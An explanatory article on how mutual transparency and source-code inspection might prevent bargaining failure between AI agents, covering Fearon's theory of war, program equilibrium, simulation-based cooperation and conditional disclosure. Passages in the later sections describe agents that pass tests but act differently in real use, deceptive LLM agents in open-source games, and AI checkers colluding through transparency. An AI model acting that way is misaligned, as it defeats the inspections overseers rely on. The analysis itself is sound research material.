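# Mutual transparency and source-code inspection as a remedy for bargaining failure between AI agents

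## How private information makes bargaining fail, and the proposal to inspect

Mutual transparency, in the study of conflict between AI systems, is the ability of two agents to read and verify facts about each other before they bargain. The facts might be the source code an agent runs, the policy it will follow, or something private, such as how much it would lose in a fight. Human negotiators can verify little of this, so when one mentions a better offer elsewhere, the other has to guess whether it exists. An AI agent is a program, and could in principle show its code to the other side. Researchers have therefore proposed inspection as a remedy for bargaining failure, an outcome that every party likes less than some agreement they could have reached. War is the classic example. It is still unclear whether inspection would remove the conflict that comes from uncertainty, and whether it could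 do so without giving one side a larger share of the gains.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on conflict between AI systems, argues in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* that intelligence alone does not prevent bargaining failure. Its example is the Cuban Missile Crisis. Both governments would have regarded nuclear war as a moral catastrophe, but they came close to one anyway. A superintelligent Kennedy and a superintelligent Khrushchev would still have had to settle on one of many tolerable agreements, each better for one side than for the other.

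### Why rational parties fight

The theory behind the proposal comes from the study of war. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) starts from the fact that both sides lose something by fighting, whoever wins. Both know this beforehand, so both should prefer to agree on the result they expect and avoid those losses. Fearon asks why they sometimes fight anyway.

Suppose the prize has a total value of 1, A wins a fight with probability *p*, and fighting costs A *c* and B *k*. A then expects *p* − *c* from a fight and B expects 1 − *p* − *k*. These are their disagreement payoffs, which are what each gets if they reach no agreement. An agent's reservation value is the worst deal it would still accept in place of disagreement, and here it equals the disagreement payoff. If a deal gives A a share *x* and B the rest, A prefers it to fighting when *x* is above *p* − *c*, and B prefers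 it when *x* is below *p* + *k*. The interval between these points has width *c* + *k*, so it exists whenever fighting costs anything. In Fearon's illustration, $100 is at stake, the odds are even, and fighting costs each side $20. A fight is then worth $30 to each side, and any split that gives each between $31 and $69 is better for both.

The argument assumes that the parties can divide the prize and do not gamble for its own sake. Fearon thinks truly indivisible prizes are rare, because parties can usually add side payments, link the dispute to another issue or draw lots. If he is right, saying that each side expected to gain by fighting does little to explain why they fought, because there was still a deal that both would have preferred.

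Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, carries the analysis over to artificial general intelligences (AGIs), meaning AI systems with broad abilities at or above the human level. If agents maximise expected utility, Clifton holds, a conflict that leaves all of them worse off must come from private information, from an inability to commit, or from miscoordination, apart from a few implausible edge cases. (Agents that do not find conflict costly, for instance because they are purely spiteful, fall outside the puzzle.)

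Private information causes conflict only if its holder has a reason to keep it private or cannot credibly disclose it. If two agents would both gain by sharing what they know, and could do so credibly, they would share it and then settle.

Agents that know everything about each other can still fail to reach a bargain if they cannot commit to keeping it. Fearon's simplest example is a first-strike advantage. Suppose A wins with probability *f* if it attacks and *s* if it defends. Once *f* − *s* exceeds *c* + *k*, every division of the prize leaves at least one side better off attacking, so no peaceful division holds without an enforcer. A rising power creates the same problem over time. It cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength, so a declining rival may fight now to avoid the peace it would have to accept later.

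Miscoordination occurs when each agent commits to a demand without knowing what the other will commit to, and the demands are incompatible.

### A numerical example

Private information is where the case for inspection is most direct, and a small example shows how the damage arises. Two AI agents, A and B, contest a resource worth 100. Each wins a fight with probability 1/2. Fighting costs A 20, so a fight pays A 30 on average, and both agents know it. A does not know B's type, the private facts about B that affect payoffs. Here the type is just B's cost of fighting:

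- With probability 0.2, B is tough. Fighting costs it 10 and pays it 40.
- With probability 0.4, B is medium. Fighting costs it 25 and pays it 25.
- With probability 0.4, B is soft. Fighting costs it 40 and pays it 10.

A makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer, and B either accepts it or fights, accepting if indifferent. A and B could both gain from a deal whatever B's type, since even A and a tough B get a combined total of only 70 from a fight. A has only three offers worth considering, because any amount in between gives B more without persuading another type to accept.

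| A's offer to B | Types that accept | Chance of a fight | A's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | all | 0 | 60 |
| 25 | medium and soft | 0.2 | 0.8 × 75 + 0.2 × 30 = 66 |
| 10 | soft | 0.6 | 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 30 = 54 |

If A lowers its offer from 40 to 25, it gains 15 when B is medium or soft. It loses 30 when B is tough, because A then gets 30 from a fight instead of 60 from a deal. Weighted by probability, the gain is 12 and the loss is 6. Lowering the offer again to 10 would gain A another 15 when B is soft but lose it 45 when B is medium, and these two types are equally likely. So A offers 25 and fights the tough type.

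A expects 66. B expects 28, because it gets 25 with probability 0.8 and 40 with probability 0.2. The remaining 6 is the expected loss from bargaining failure, since a fight between A and a tough B destroys 30 and happens with probability 0.2. A weighed this risk correctly and found it worth taking. It would offer B 40 to guarantee peace only if its own losses from fighting exceeded 50.

Fearon proves the general result for a cost that can take any value. Let *H* be the probability distribution of B's cost and *h* its density. A demand of *x* leads to war if B's cost is below *x* − *p*, and A's best demand, when it lies between the extremes, satisfies

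*h*(*x* − *p*) / (1 − *H*(*x* − *p*)) = 1 / (*x* − *p* + *c*).

The left side is the rate at which acceptance turns into war as A's demand increases slightly. On the right, *x* − *p* + *c* is what A loses when the result is war instead of acceptance. If A's cost of fighting is small enough, its best demand always carries some risk of war.

A soft B would have settled for 10 but gets 25. The extra 15 is its information rent, the amount an agent gets above its reservation value because the other side does not know that value. A gives up this 15 because it cannot tell a soft B from a medium one.

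A cannot find out whether B is tough just by asking. If A offered 40 to any B that claimed to be tough, every B would make the claim. Fearon shows that if B loses nothing by making an announcement, and A does not choose its demand at random, A makes the same demand whatever B says and the risk of war does not change. German leaders reasoned in much the same way in July 1914. On the 18th the German secretary of state wrote that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. To be believed, a tough party has to do something that a softer one would not dare to do, such as mobilising its troops, and such acts carry a real risk of war themselves.

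The example also makes the agents' bargaining easier by assuming that both know the probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that systems from separate developers could finish training with different beliefs about such probabilities, and no rule of rationality picks one set of beliefs as correct. A threat that one system considers credible might then look like a bluff to the other.

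### Private information on both sides

A could avoid the loss of 6 by offering 40 every time, but it prefers not to. If B made the offer instead, it would offer A its known reservation value of 30, A would accept, and there would be no fight. When both sides hold private information, changing the bargaining procedure cannot in general restore efficiency. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved this for one seller and one buyer of a single object.

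In Myerson and Satterthwaite's model, each trader knows its own value for the object but only the distribution of the other's. The two values are independent, their ranges overlap, and every value within a range is possible. Ideally, the rules of trade would be incentive compatible, so that neither trader gains by lying about its value. Neither trader would expect to lose by taking part, and the object would change hands exactly when the buyer values it more. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no rules meet all three conditions unless an outsider puts in money.

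The result covers every bargaining procedure because a mediator can reproduce any equilibrium of any procedure by asking both traders for their values and then playing their equilibrium strategies for them. If a trader could gain by lying to the mediator, it could also gain by playing differently in the original procedure, so the original strategies would not be an equilibrium. Honest reports to a mediator can therefore achieve whatever bargaining can, and it is enough to study honest reports.

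The obstacle is again the information rent. Suppose the buyer's and seller's values are both uniform on [0, 1], so that the gains from trade average 1/6 if every worthwhile trade happens. Under fully efficient rules, the buyer and seller must each receive an average rent of 1/6 to report their values truthfully. These rents total 1/3, twice the gains from trade, and the shortfall of 1/6 is the outside subsidy that Myerson and Satterthwaite calculate.

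They also found how much the traders can gain without a subsidy. In the split-the-difference auction, both name a price at the same moment, and if the buyer's is higher they trade at the average. In one equilibrium, the seller asks for two thirds of its value plus 1/4, and the buyer bids two thirds of its value plus 1/12. A seller with a value of 0.4 therefore asks about 0.52 and a buyer with a value of 0.6 bids about 0.48, so they don't trade, although a deal would have created 0.2 of value. They trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. Crawford (2015) reports in *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading* that the traders realise an average gain of 9/64 out of a possible 1/6, or about 0.14 out of 0.17, and trade in 9/32 of cases when they should trade in half. For uniform values, no other rules do better. The traders miss nearly half of the worthwhile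 deals but only about 16 percent of the value, because the deals they miss are the small ones.

The loss can be much larger with other distributions. *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best possible rules lose at most half of the gains; in some cases the loss comes arbitrarily close to half. In other cases nothing is lost. If the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 brings about every worthwhile trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite give this example to show that their theorem needs values spread over a whole range. The theorem is also about traders in equilibrium. Crawford calculates that traders who each expect the other to name a price at random would shade their own prices further and trade in only one case in eight.

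*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) reports 15,000 negotiations in which five language models from 2025 haggled over goods, each side with a private limit price. When a deal could benefit both sides, the models closed one in 86 to 98 percent of cases, depending on the model and its role. The division of the gains varied far more. As a buyer, OpenAI's o3 kept 47 percent of them on average. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest, kept 24 percent, and closed the fewest deals of any buyer. Bergemann and colleagues attribute this to its revealing too early what it was willing to pay. The models also differed in patience and opening bids, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of early disclosure, but the result is what one would expect if a buyer's share of the gains depends on the seller not knowing its limit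 price.

### What an inspection could reveal

If bargaining fails because one agent cannot credibly tell another what it knows, the natural remedy is to let the other agent inspect it. Clifton suggests that AGIs could make copies of themselves and let their counterparts examine the copies until they are satisfied. Earlier work had shown how programs that read each other's code before acting can cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does best by betraying the other, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. That work assumed that everyone knew the payoffs. DiGiovanni and Clifton observe in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* that it had neglected private information, which greater transparency might also help with.

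"Inspection" can mean at least three disclosures, however, and they have quite different effects on the bargain.

An inspector might read the policy that binds an agent, such as "accept 25 or more, otherwise fight". This addresses the inability to commit, because an agent that can show it will keep an agreement gives the other side a reason to sign one. The policy need not reveal the agent's type. Suppose a soft B binds itself to refuse anything under 40 and lets A read the rule before A makes its offer. A does best to offer 40, although B would get only 10 from a fight. This kind of transparency can increase the inspected agent's share.

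If A can instead read B's reservation value, it offers exactly the least that B will accept. A and the tough type no longer fight, but A's offer to the soft type falls from 25 to 10.

Weak points are facts that would help an opponent win, such as a gap in a defence or the details of a secret weapon. Clifton distinguishes them from strength by using two variables. The variable θ measures an agent's military strength and determines its chance of winning, while *v* is information about secret military technology. A rival that learns only θ can replace the war with a lottery at the same odds, but one that learns *v* can change the odds. In the running example, each percentage point that A adds to its chance of winning lowers B's expected payoff from a fight by 1. B never gets less than its reservation value, even if A reads it, but A's knowledge of B's weak points lowers that value.

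Before the 1904 war between Russia and Japan, Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty. Fearon argues that Japan might have gained by correcting the Russians but could not do so. The Russians had no reason to believe a mere announcement about the quality of the Japanese army, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work. An AI agent that opens its source code could face the same problem if the file that determines what it will accept also shows how to attack it. Clifton acknowledges that it may be difficult to disclose only the harmless part.

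Whether an agent would agree to an inspection depends on whether it gains compared with opaque bargaining, in which neither side can inspect the other. In the example, opaque bargaining gives A a payoff of 66 and gives B 40 if it is tough and 25 if it is medium or soft. If A could read B's costs and nothing else changed, no fight would ever occur, but B's average payoff would fall from 28 to 22. An agent in B's position therefore has reason to refuse, and if it does, fights will still occur. Clifton adds that an agent may also fall behind in an early race between AI systems if it stops to build a more transparent successor.

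A better-designed arrangement might leave both sides better off, but they would have to agree on which one. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that any choice among solutions favours one system over another, so the choice is a further bargain that can fail for the same reasons as the first. It proposes that human developers coordinate early, before they know how each arrangement would treat them. In the example, two developers with even chances of ending up in A's place or B's would each expect 47 from bargaining without inspection and 50 if A could read B's costs. Both would therefore vote for inspection, but a developer that already knew its system would be B would vote against it.

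## Program equilibrium: agreements between agents that read each other's code

Suppose two developers have agreed to inspection, so each agent can read the other's program. Game theorists model this as a program game, in which each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then chooses an action. A program equilibrium is a set of programs in which no player can gain by being the only one to switch programs. It is a Nash equilibrium, the standard notion of a stable outcome in game theory, for a game in which players choose programs instead of actions. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the concept in 2004, and researchers now also call the study of program games open-source game theory.

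### The exact-copy program

The usual test case is the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, which the players face only once, so neither can reward or punish the other later. In each cell below, Player 1's payoff comes first.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Player 1 defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player who defects gets 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects, so both players defect unless something commits them to cooperating.

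Tennenholtz's remedy, which Critch (2016) sets out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, is a program that cooperates if the text of the other player's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. When both players submit this program, both cooperate and each gets 3.

Player 1 cannot do better by submitting a different program. To get 5, it would have to defect while Player 2 cooperates, but Player 2's program cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, which would also cooperate. It defects against any other program, so Player 1 would get at most 1. The players need no outside enforcer, because Player 1 cannot change its program without changing how Player 2's program responds. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, since a player whose counterpart always defects gains nothing by submitting a more cooperative program.

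Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, trace the same program to work by Howard and McAfee in the 1980s. They call it CliqueBot because it cooperates only within the clique of its own copies. This is a weakness, because if one developer adds a comment to the code, the texts no longer match, both programs defect and each player gets 1. Critch notes that the same happens if one developer writes in C++ and the other in Python. A program could instead carry a list of acceptable texts, but someone would have to draw up the list beforehand, and developers who can agree on one have already done most of the coordinating.

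### Programs that prove things about each other

Programs with different source code can behave the same way, and their behaviour is what matters to a counterpart. Barasz and colleagues therefore study a program called FairBot, which searches for a mathematical proof that its counterpart will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so it never gets the payoff of 0.

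Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, though this is not obvious. Each needs a proof that the other will cooperate, which depends on what the other can prove, and so on without end, so it looks as if both searches must fail. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) reports that when about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty were asked over several talks what the two programs would do, about 95 percent predicted defection.

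The reason is Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic. For any statement P, a proof system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. The system cannot prove this conditional for most statements, but it can prove it from the FairBots' code when P is the statement that both programs cooperate.

1. Each FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that the other one does.
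2. A proof that both cooperate yields a proof that each one does.
3. So if P is provable, both programs cooperate and P is true. The proof system can establish this just from the text of the two programs.
4. By Löb's theorem, P is provable. Both searches succeed, and both programs cooperate.

The proof of Löb's theorem avoids the endless regress by using a sentence that refers to itself. Critch and colleagues paraphrase it, for this case, as "If this sentence is verified, then the agents will cooperate." Suppose the agents verify this sentence. They can then also verify that they will cooperate, so their code makes them cooperate. This is what the sentence asserts, so this reasoning proves the sentence. The agents can therefore verify it, and they cooperate.

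A real computer cannot search through every possible proof. Critch proved a version of the theorem for programs that look only at proofs of up to *k* characters, and showed that two such FairBots cooperate once *k* is large enough, even if their text and limits differ. A blind search would take time exponential in the proof's length, but Critch and colleagues point out that a program could try the known proof first and finish in a fraction of a second.

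Programs like FairBot reward legibility, which is how easily and reliably others can learn from inspection what an agent will do or what it values. If an agent's code is too tangled for their proof search, they defect against it even if it would have cooperated. This is a serious obstacle for present AI systems. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) observe in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network.

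What a program does when it finds no proof also matters. Critch and colleagues compare the bounded FairBot, which defects unless it finds a proof of cooperation, with a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof of defection. The argument from Löb's theorem works just as well with "defect" in place of "cooperate", so two copies of the second program defect against each other when *k* is large. With a very small *k* they would have found no proof and cooperated, so in this case the agents fall into conflict because they are better at inspecting each other.

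*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) settled what happens when the two kinds of program meet. For every *k*, the program that requires a proof of cooperation defects and the other cooperates, so with the payoffs above the first gets 5 and the second gets 0. The paper also refuted the published answer to an exercise about a related program facing one that always cooperates. Critch and colleagues had marked that exercise as easy, so even experts who have the full text of a program a few lines long can mispredict what it will do.

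FairBot has another drawback for a player who wants the largest possible payoff. Against a program that always cooperates, it gets 3 when it could have gotten 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to get the 5. It cooperates only if it can prove that its counterpart will cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot therefore cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against programs that always cooperate. An agent that lets others read its code thus has reason to make its concessions conditional.

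### Programs that simulate each other

A program can simulate its counterpart by running the counterpart's code, instead of proving what it will do. If both programs do this, each simulation starts another one and neither program ever finishes. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this problem with a program that cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates its counterpart playing against this same program and copies the counterpart's action in that simulation.

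If both players submit the program with ε = 0.1, each simulation in the chain has a one-in-ten chance of being the last, so the chain always ends, after nine simulations on average. The last program cooperates, the one above it copies that move, and so on up to the actual players, who both cooperate with certainty.

A player whose program always defects would get 5 one time in ten and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1.4, which is much less than 3. Defecting only some of the time does not help either, provided ε is below one third. Because of its first move, the program averages 0.9 instead of 1 against a constant defector.

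Oesterheld likens the program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. The players play only once, but the nested simulations take the place of earlier rounds. The method needs only the ability to run the counterpart, so it also works on programs that nobody can analyse. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that a simulating program and a proof-based one also form a cooperative equilibrium, so developers don't have to choose the same repair.

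With three or more players, the number of simulations grows exponentially, because a program that simulates two others starts nearly two new simulations for each one it runs. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs a shared sequence of random numbers, which each program uses to work out how deep the simulations should go. They also prove that without shared randomness, simulating programs cannot reach every outcome possible in program games generally.

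### The folk theorem and its limits

That range of outcomes is very large. A folk theorem shows that a very wide range of payoffs can be sustained in equilibrium. *A Commitment Folk Theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) proves that when two players can make conditional commitments, every combination of payoffs that is feasible and individually rational is the outcome of some equilibrium. A combination is feasible if the players can produce it through some choice of actions, possibly random ones, and individually rational if each player gets at least what it could secure when the other acts only to hurt it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, that minimum is 1.

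Bastianello and Ismail (2021), in *Conditional strategy equilibrium*, prove a simpler version. The players pick a target outcome, and each commits to play its part if the other does, and otherwise to take whatever action hurts the other most. A player gains nothing by deviating, because it then gets no more than its minimum, and the target gives it at least that much.

Conditional commitments can also clash. In an example like Bastianello and Ismail's, one person commits to go on holiday if and only if a friend goes, and the friend commits to go if and only if the first person stays at home. No outcome satisfies both commitments. If each had committed to do the same as the other, both going and both staying at home would satisfy the commitments. Kalai and colleagues set up the available commitments so that such circularities do not arise.

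The theorem assumes that the players know each other's payoffs. In the running example, if all three types of B submit the same program text, A will not learn B's cost of fighting by reading it. A may then still prefer to offer 25 and risk a fight, as in opaque bargaining, even though both sides can now bind themselves to a deal. DiGiovanni and Clifton address this case with programs that disclose private information conditionally.

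Even when the payoffs are known, the theorem permits almost any division of the gains. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the players could agree that Player 1 always cooperates and Player 2 cooperates with probability 0.4. Player 1 then averages 1.2 and Player 2 averages 4.2. If both programs defect against anything but the agreed counterpart, Player 1 would get at most 1 by changing its program, so it does better to keep the agreement. This agreement is an equilibrium, and so is the one in which both players get 3.

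The same thing happens in the running example if A knows that B is soft. Each side submits a program that demands a share of the 100, and they fight if the demands add up to more than 100. Each program demands the agreed share if it recognises the agreed counterpart, and demands everything otherwise. Every division that gives A between 30 and 90 is then an equilibrium, because it leaves neither side worse off than a fight would, and the theorem gives no reason to expect one rather than another. Reading each other's code lets A and B make any of these deals binding, but they still have to settle on the same one, and they may fail to.

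### When inspection reveals only part of a program

In the cases so far, each agent reads the other's whole program. Duclaux and colleagues study what happens when it learns less, for example only which family of models its counterpart belongs to. They represent an inspection by a transparency map. For each program a player might submit, the map gives a probability distribution over possible programs, which the other player's program receives as its belief about what was submitted. Under full transparency, the distribution puts all its weight on the true program. If the inspection reveals nothing, the distribution is the same whatever the player submits.

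A player has undetectable deviations if, for any program it might submit, any belief that program might receive, and any possible action, it can find another program that takes that action and that the other player cannot tell from the original. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of pure program equilibria (where players do not choose their programs at random) are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the original game, so inspection does not change which outcomes the players can sustain.

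The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that in some pure program equilibrium, Player 1 would gain in the original game by changing its action while Player 2's action stayed the same. Player 1 could then replace its program with a lookalike that takes the better action. Player 2's program would receive the same belief and act as before, so Player 1 would gain, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium. In every pure program equilibrium, therefore, each player's action is a best response to the other's, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection.

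In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both sides defect in every pure equilibrium even if only one of them has lookalikes. The side with lookalikes defects, and the other side defects too because it would get 0 by cooperating with a defector.

How much an inspector reads is thus a poor measure of what the inspection achieves. It could read nearly all of an agent's code and gain nothing if the unread part can reverse the agent's action. The exact-copy program, by contrast, has to check only whether the two texts match. Duclaux and colleagues give behavioural testing as a practical case. An agent observed only on test inputs can behave differently on all other inputs, so testing restrains it only if it cannot tell a test from the real interaction. Similarly, if a soft B could show A a rule to refuse anything under 40 but run a lookalike that accepts 10, A would have no reason to raise its offer.

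Duclaux and colleagues also measured how much transparency is needed for cooperation in a collection of eight programs: one that always cooperates, one that always defects, four that simulate their counterpart against various opponents, and the two proof-based programs that Critch and colleagues had compared. The payoffs were 3, 2, 0 and −1 instead of 5, 3, 1 and 0. They used computer-checked proofs to establish what each pair of programs does. The behavior of two pairs depends on an open problem about the length of proofs, so they assumed one answer to that problem and repeated the analysis with the other.

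Under full transparency, Duclaux and colleagues found three groups of equilibria. In the first, both players always cooperate and get 2. In the second, both cooperate with probability 11/18 and they get 1.5 on average. In the third, both always defect and get 0. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each player chooses, with probability at least 1/9, the program that defects unless it finds a proof of cooperation. No other program appears in all of these equilibria. They then simulated populations in which programs with above-average payoffs become more common. All the populations ended in full cooperation under one answer to the open problem, and 95.9 percent did under the other.

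The study varied transparency by giving the programs noisy signals about their counterparts, based on similarity in either behaviour or code. It measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the counterpart's identity that the signal removes, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. Each program also had a caution level. A program with a level of 0.8, for example, cooperated only if it assigned a probability of at least 0.8 to its counterpart being a program with which it would cooperate.

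Full cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency rose. With behavioural signals and a caution level of 0.8, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 produced mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium existed, and every simulated population reached it. At a caution level of 0.5, the threshold was 0.14 for behavioural signals and 0.07 for signals from code. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency to cooperate. Below the thresholds, populations ended in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges where they cycled without settling.

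These thresholds are not estimates for real AI systems. Some abruptness is expected with eight programs and a fixed cutoff for cooperating. Under the other answer to the open problem, there is no single threshold, although high transparency still leads to full cooperation. The programs were not designed to pass for one another, as an agent trying to exploit its inspector might be. Duclaux and colleagues also warn that AI systems meant to check one another could use the same transparency to collude.

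### Language models in program games

The programs in this theory are short and mostly hand-written. Language models can write their own programs and read each other's, and two groups of researchers tried this in 2025.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested how well models understand strategic code. They asked models whether each of 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88.0 percent of the time with comments and informative class names removed, and 84.2 percent of the time when every name in the code was replaced with a meaningless string. Models did worse on programs that sometimes act at random. An inspector with o4-mini's 88.0 percent accuracy would misjudge about one program in eight, on a question much simpler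 than most that arise in bargaining.

They then had agents based on Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model, write programs. In each of ten rounds, the agents submitted new programs, which received each other's code and played ten moves of the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Before writing, an agent could read its opponent's program from the previous round. Some agents were told only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive where it helped.

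The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often and were the only ones to use feints with any frequency, but they did not do substantially better than their opponents. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the payoffs to project how populations would change as successful types became more common, and found that a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were each stable. In the Coin Game, where players collect coins on a grid and can take each other's coins at the owner's expense, the plain payoff maximisers displaced both other types.

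Reading code may not explain much of the cooperation. The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first round and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they became simpler over time and settled into variants of tit for tat, which uses only the other player's past moves and works because the game is repeated. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about one-shot games, in which reading the code is the only way to make cooperation worthwhile.

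In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) represent each agent's policy as source code, because one neural network can hardly read another. The input would have to hold millions or billions of parameters, and two networks that behave alike can have completely different ones. For each agent, o4-mini read the other agent's program, wrote a program in response, and revised it after seeing error messages and payoffs. The two agents took turns, and at the end the method kept the pair of programs with the highest combined payoff.

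The agents quickly found the best outcome in three simple coordination games. One of these games pays each agent 11 for the best combination of moves and −30 for some mistakes, and the agents reached the maximum combined payoff of 22. Results were unstable in a harder task, in which two agents had to meet on a grid to collect food together. A few runs came close to the best known score of about 0.554, but the average fluctuated and fell towards the end. All of the tasks were fully cooperative, so neither agent had a reason to mislead the other or hold out for a larger share.

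## Disclosing private information on condition of an agreement

Even if A and B can read each other's programs and bind themselves to a deal, A still does not know how much a fight would harm B. If B could prove the amount and chose to do so, A could make an offer that B would accept, and the two might need nothing more elaborate. Whether B would volunteer the proof depends on what A would conclude from a refusal.

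### How silence can give an agent away

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 that agents who can prove what they know often do so, because others take silence as bad news. Economists call this unraveling. Suppose ten sellers each own one good, and the goods are worth $100, $200 and so on up to $1,000. Buyers cannot judge the goods themselves, but each seller can prove the value of its good for free. If every seller keeps silent, buyers pay the average, $550, so sellers whose goods are worth $600 or more do better to prove it. Buyers then know that a silent seller's good is worth at most $500, and pay the new average, $300. The $400 and $500 sellers then disclose as well. The price of an unproven good drops to $200 and then to $150, until only the $100 seller, who gains nothing from a proof, stays silent. Buyers learn what every good is worth, although no rule forces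 anyone to disclose.

DiGiovanni and Clifton review cases in which this process stops early or never starts. One reason may be the cost of disclosure. If a proof costs $120, the $300 seller would keep only $180 after paying for it, so the sellers of the three cheapest goods stay silent and sell at the average of $200. The process can also fail when it is unclear whether an agent is able to disclose. If some owners of good wares cannot prove their quality, buyers cannot treat silence as a sure sign of poor quality, and sellers of poor goods can stay silent without being identified. Similarly, if nobody yet knows how to analyse some AI agents, an agent that could open itself to inspection but would rather not could pass for one of them.

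Unraveling also needs somebody who gains by speaking first, and in the running example nobody does. A makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, so a tough B that proved its cost would get an offer of 40, which is what it already expects from a fight. A medium B gets 25 either way, and a soft B can only lose. Because of these ties, several outcomes are equilibria:

| Who discloses | A's offer to a silent B | A's expected payoff | B's expected payoff |
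|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | 25 | 66 | 28 |
| tough only | 25 | 72 | 28 |
| tough and medium | 10 | 78 | 22 |

*From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies this kind of situation, in which an agent does not want to reveal everything because the other side would then hold it to its reservation value. The paper proves that voluntary disclosure can produce virtually the same payoffs as a designer could by choosing what the other side learns. It also warns that an agent may end up worse off than if it had no evidence to show. This happens to a soft B in the last row, which gets 10 instead of 25 because A now takes silence as proof of softness.

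### A secret that comes with a weakness

When an agent would otherwise do equally well by disclosing or staying silent, any harm from disclosing gives it a reason to stay silent. Disclosure causes such harm in DiGiovanni and Clifton's main example, which is adapted from a model of war by Slantchev and Tarar. Two countries dispute a territory worth 1. Country 1 proposes a split, and country 2 accepts it or goes to war. Country 2 wins a war with probability *p* if its army is strong and *w* if it is weak, and only country 2 knows which. War reduces country 1's payoff by *c* and country 2's by *k*.

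Country 2 also has a weak point in one of two places. Country 1 can launch a sneak attack on either place, whether or not there is a war. It would lose more by attacking the wrong place than it would gain by attacking the right one, so it attacks neither if both are equally likely to be the weak point. Inspectors who came to assess country 2's army would learn where the weak point is.

The calculation for country 1 is the one A faced, as DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022), in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, an earlier version of the paper, work out. An offer that only a weak country 2 would accept saves country 1 *p* − *w* if country 2 is weak, but leads to a war that wastes *c* + *k* if it is strong. Country 1 therefore makes the low offer if it thinks the probability *q* of a strong army is small enough:

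*q* < (*p* − *w*) / (*p* − *w* + *c* + *k*).

Suppose *p* is 0.6, *w* is 0.3 and each side's cost of war is 0.1. Country 1 then makes the low offer whenever it thinks the chance that country 2 has a strong army is below 60 percent. A strong country 2 rejects the offer and expects 0.5 from the war. If country 2 had admitted the inspectors, country 1 would have offered it 0.5 and then attacked the weak point. If that attack reduced country 2's payoff by 0.15, country 2 would be left with 0.35. Country 2 therefore keeps the inspectors out, and the countries fight a war that both would have given something up to avoid.

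DiGiovanni and Clifton say that without the weak point, a strong country 2 would prefer to prove its strength, so others could infer that a country that stayed silent was weak. But under their own payoffs, the strong country would be indifferent, because it would get 0.5 whether it disclosed or fought. With the weak point, it does worse by disclosing than by fighting.

Conditional disclosure means revealing private information only to a counterpart that has committed to an agreement. In the example, country 2 admits the inspectors only if country 1 has committed to divide the territory in proportion to each side's chance of winning and not to exploit the weak point. If country 2 is strong, it then gets 0.6 and country 1 gets 0.4, whereas a war would have given them 0.5 and 0.3. Country 1 learns where the weak point is, but its commitment prevents it from using that information.

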